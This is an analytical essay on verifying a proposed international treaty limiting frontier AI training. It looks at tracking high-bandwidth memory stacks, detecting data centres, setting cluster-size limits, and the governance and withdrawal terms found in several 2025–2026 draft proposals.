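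Later work has mostly tested how far the argument holds. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre must be to escape detection. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the threshold rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites, but a state that tries to hide a data centre may be able to hide a larger one, and the paper cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

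Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they weaken the link between computing power and danger. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and a dangerous model took 10²⁵ today, developers could train an equally dangerous model within the limit after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one.

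### The four properties applied to HBM

HBM plants are easy to detect because they are large and take years to build. HBM stacks are not. A stack covers about 110 square millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so the 800,000 stacks in 100,000 accelerators have a volume of about:

800,000 × 110 mm² × 0.775 mm ≈ 68 million mm³, or 68 litres

Without packing material, the high-bandwidth memory stacks would fit in a large suitcase. Inspectors would have to follow them from the factory, or wait until they were inside accelerators in a large data centre.

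An HBM maker can refuse to sell to a customer, but it can't switch off stacks it has already delivered, so China's stockpile stayed useful after the American ban.

Of the four properties, quantifiability fits HBM best, because each type of accelerator takes a fixed number of stacks. Anyone who diverted chips would have to falsify both the memory makers' delivery records and the foundries' count of processors.

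The comparison would need to be strict, though. American rules require some HBM sellers to report unexplained losses in packaging above 1%. The three makers' 2026 output of about 3,750 PB is equivalent to 104 million 36 GB stacks. If inspectors allowed the same 1% everywhere, a million stacks a year could disappear without a report, enough for 130,000 accelerators. Packaging plants also ruin some stacks, so inspectors would have to check the scrap.

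HBM production will become less concentrated if China's CXMT learns to make HBM in volume, and TSMC and ASML are already tighter control points. A treaty that tracked only HBM would also miss accelerators that work without it. These include the Cerebras machines that trained Abu Dhabi's Jais model and, by Epoch AI's estimate, half of Huawei's 2026 output. HBM is therefore more useful as a check on other records than as the main thing to control.

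### What a count of stacks could show

If inspectors knew how many stacks a state had, they could calculate the largest training run it could carry out:

operations = (stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) × peak speed × share of peak reached × time

For 800,000 stacks in Nvidia B300s that run at a third of their peak speed for 90 days, this gives:

100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

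That is about 200 times the computation that Meta used for Llama 3 70B. With the same number of stacks, a state could do 3.5 times as much computation on Nvidia's Rubin but less than a third as much on Huawei's 910C. Inspectors would therefore need to know the type of accelerator as well as the number of stacks.

Counting memory stacks at the factory would not show where the accelerators are, because most stacks go to Taiwan for packaging and then pass through server manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten use public data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. However, the large data centres Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search.

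The owner is often not the user. Sastry and colleagues point out that cloud companies rent out most of their large data centres, so governments would also need those companies to identify their customers and report large computing jobs.

It is hard to tell from a count of accelerators whether they train models or run them, because the same hardware does both. Inspectors would have to look inside the data centre. Training moves far more data between accelerators than running a model does, so inspectors could measure network traffic or limit the connections between machines. They could also repeat some of the operator's declared work and compare the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 such methods into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

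Limiting memory speed would be a poor way to separate training models from running them, because it would slow running them, which a treaty would permit, more than it would slow training.

### Proposals to track or restrict chip production

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, nearly all from 2025. Seven would register the location of AI chips, six would track chip production, and two would cap it. Koopmanschap and Barten name the three HBM makers among the few suppliers that make tracking feasible, and add that governments could stop production of new AI chips as a last resort.

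The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, explicitly covers memory. Inspectors would track chips from the manufacture of HBM and processors to installation in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The large amount of HBM in AI chips would also help inspectors tell them apart from phone chips made on some of the same production lines.

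The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what Llama 3 70B took. It would also require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and restrict research on better algorithms.

Memory appears again in the rule on the size of computer clusters. Owners would have to place any connected group of chips with more arithmetic speed than 16 H100s, or more memory than their 1,280 GB, in a declared data centre. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a banned run across many small clusters. It turns out to be the stricter limit for other accelerators:

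| Accelerator | Memory | Speed compared with an H100 | Most allowed by speed | Most allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 0.76 | 21 | 10 |

The rule counts all accelerator memory, not just HBM, so Huawei couldn't avoid it by using slower memory.

Other proposals focus on finished chips or processors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving every advanced chip its own digital identity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using chip foundries such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung to check that new chips do not break an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a sealed module in which a small supervising processor monitors an AI chip and enforces agreed limits. Nobody has built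 a version of this module that governments could rely on.

### Sovereign supply and enforceable limits

The enforcement proposals conflict with much of what a state would do to become less dependent. Barnett advises governments to let chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspections, and to limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them remote access instead.

Even a small state's emergency stock of AI chips would matter for enforcement. A thousand B300s have the speed of about 2,500 H100s, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. At a third of their peak speed, they would perform more than 10²⁴ operations in a week.

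A new memory plant weakens enforcement much less if an existing maker builds it in a country that accepts inspections than if an independent maker builds it in a country that refuses them. Micron's new plant in Hiroshima, for example, would give inspectors one more site to visit. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, so a few dozen memory plants should be manageable.

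But a factory also makes it easier to leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, because chips are useful for only a few years while a factory keeps producing. They worry that a state could join, build its own supply and then withdraw.

For other states, the greater worry is who would be in charge. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto over its decisions. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Jais, at about 3.1 × 10²² operations, would have needed that approval. South Korea would have no seat at first, although most HBM comes from its factories. The council could add states with particular influence over AI development, and South Korea would be an obvious candidate.

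A state that expects two foreign governments to gain this power has good reason to build its own supply or buy accelerators early. Barnett warns that states could stockpile them before a ban, as Chinese companies did with HBM in 2024. Years of public negotiation could therefore make the eventual treaty harder to enforce.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves China permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to win a deal that binds both countries. But the threat gives China another reason to support CXMT, and it would become less effective as Chinese chips improved.

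### Access in return for verification

The main proposed solution to this conflict is to reward states that accept inspections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally be allowed to buy AI chips from one another, and non-members would normally be refused. Members could also keep running existing models. This resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left.

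The offer is fairly good for a small state, which could not have trained a frontier model anyway, and the limits would apply to the leading countries too. But permission to buy chips doesn't guarantee their delivery. The state would still have to wait in the same queue, and the council could lengthen the wait by capping chip production. The promise would be worth more if the treaty also reserved some accelerators for members, as a sharing agreement could.

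The offer does much less for a state that fears Washington itself, because the United States would have a veto over the body that decides whether a member has kept the rules. After Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic, a written guarantee of access would be credible only if Washington gave up the right to suspend access unilaterally. Barnett's suggestion of remote access has the same problem.

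Spreading control more widely might help. Sastry and colleagues suggest that several parties could be required to agree before a risky training run starts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which treaty members hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any member could halt development. That would end the dominance of two governments, but it would also give more foreign governments a way to switch off a country's computers. Scher and colleagues expect reliable controls inside chips to take another two to five years to develop.

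Finke expects states to insist on a right to withdraw, and recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. That should give members time to respond if an outsider acquires enough chips to catch up. Tracking HBM could add roughly eight weeks of warning, the time between packaging and shipment. But a right to withdraw is most useful to states with their own chip factories, because a state without any would leave with only the accelerators it already had.

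The most workable compromise is probably to let members build new memory plants if they accept inspectors, and to give South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands seats on the council, with a special arrangement for Taiwan. The drawback is that members would have more factories to fall back on if the treaty collapsed. But South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan have authority over most of the memory, packaging and lithography machines that inspectors would need to monitor, so they could block a treaty that ignored them.

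The United States and China are still far from any such agreement. In September 2026 the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. China did not publicly endorse the idea, and the US trade representative said that chip export controls were not part of the proposed talks. Research on verification is further along. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on the two countries' past cooperation to explore what they could check together, and argued that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which they cooperate.
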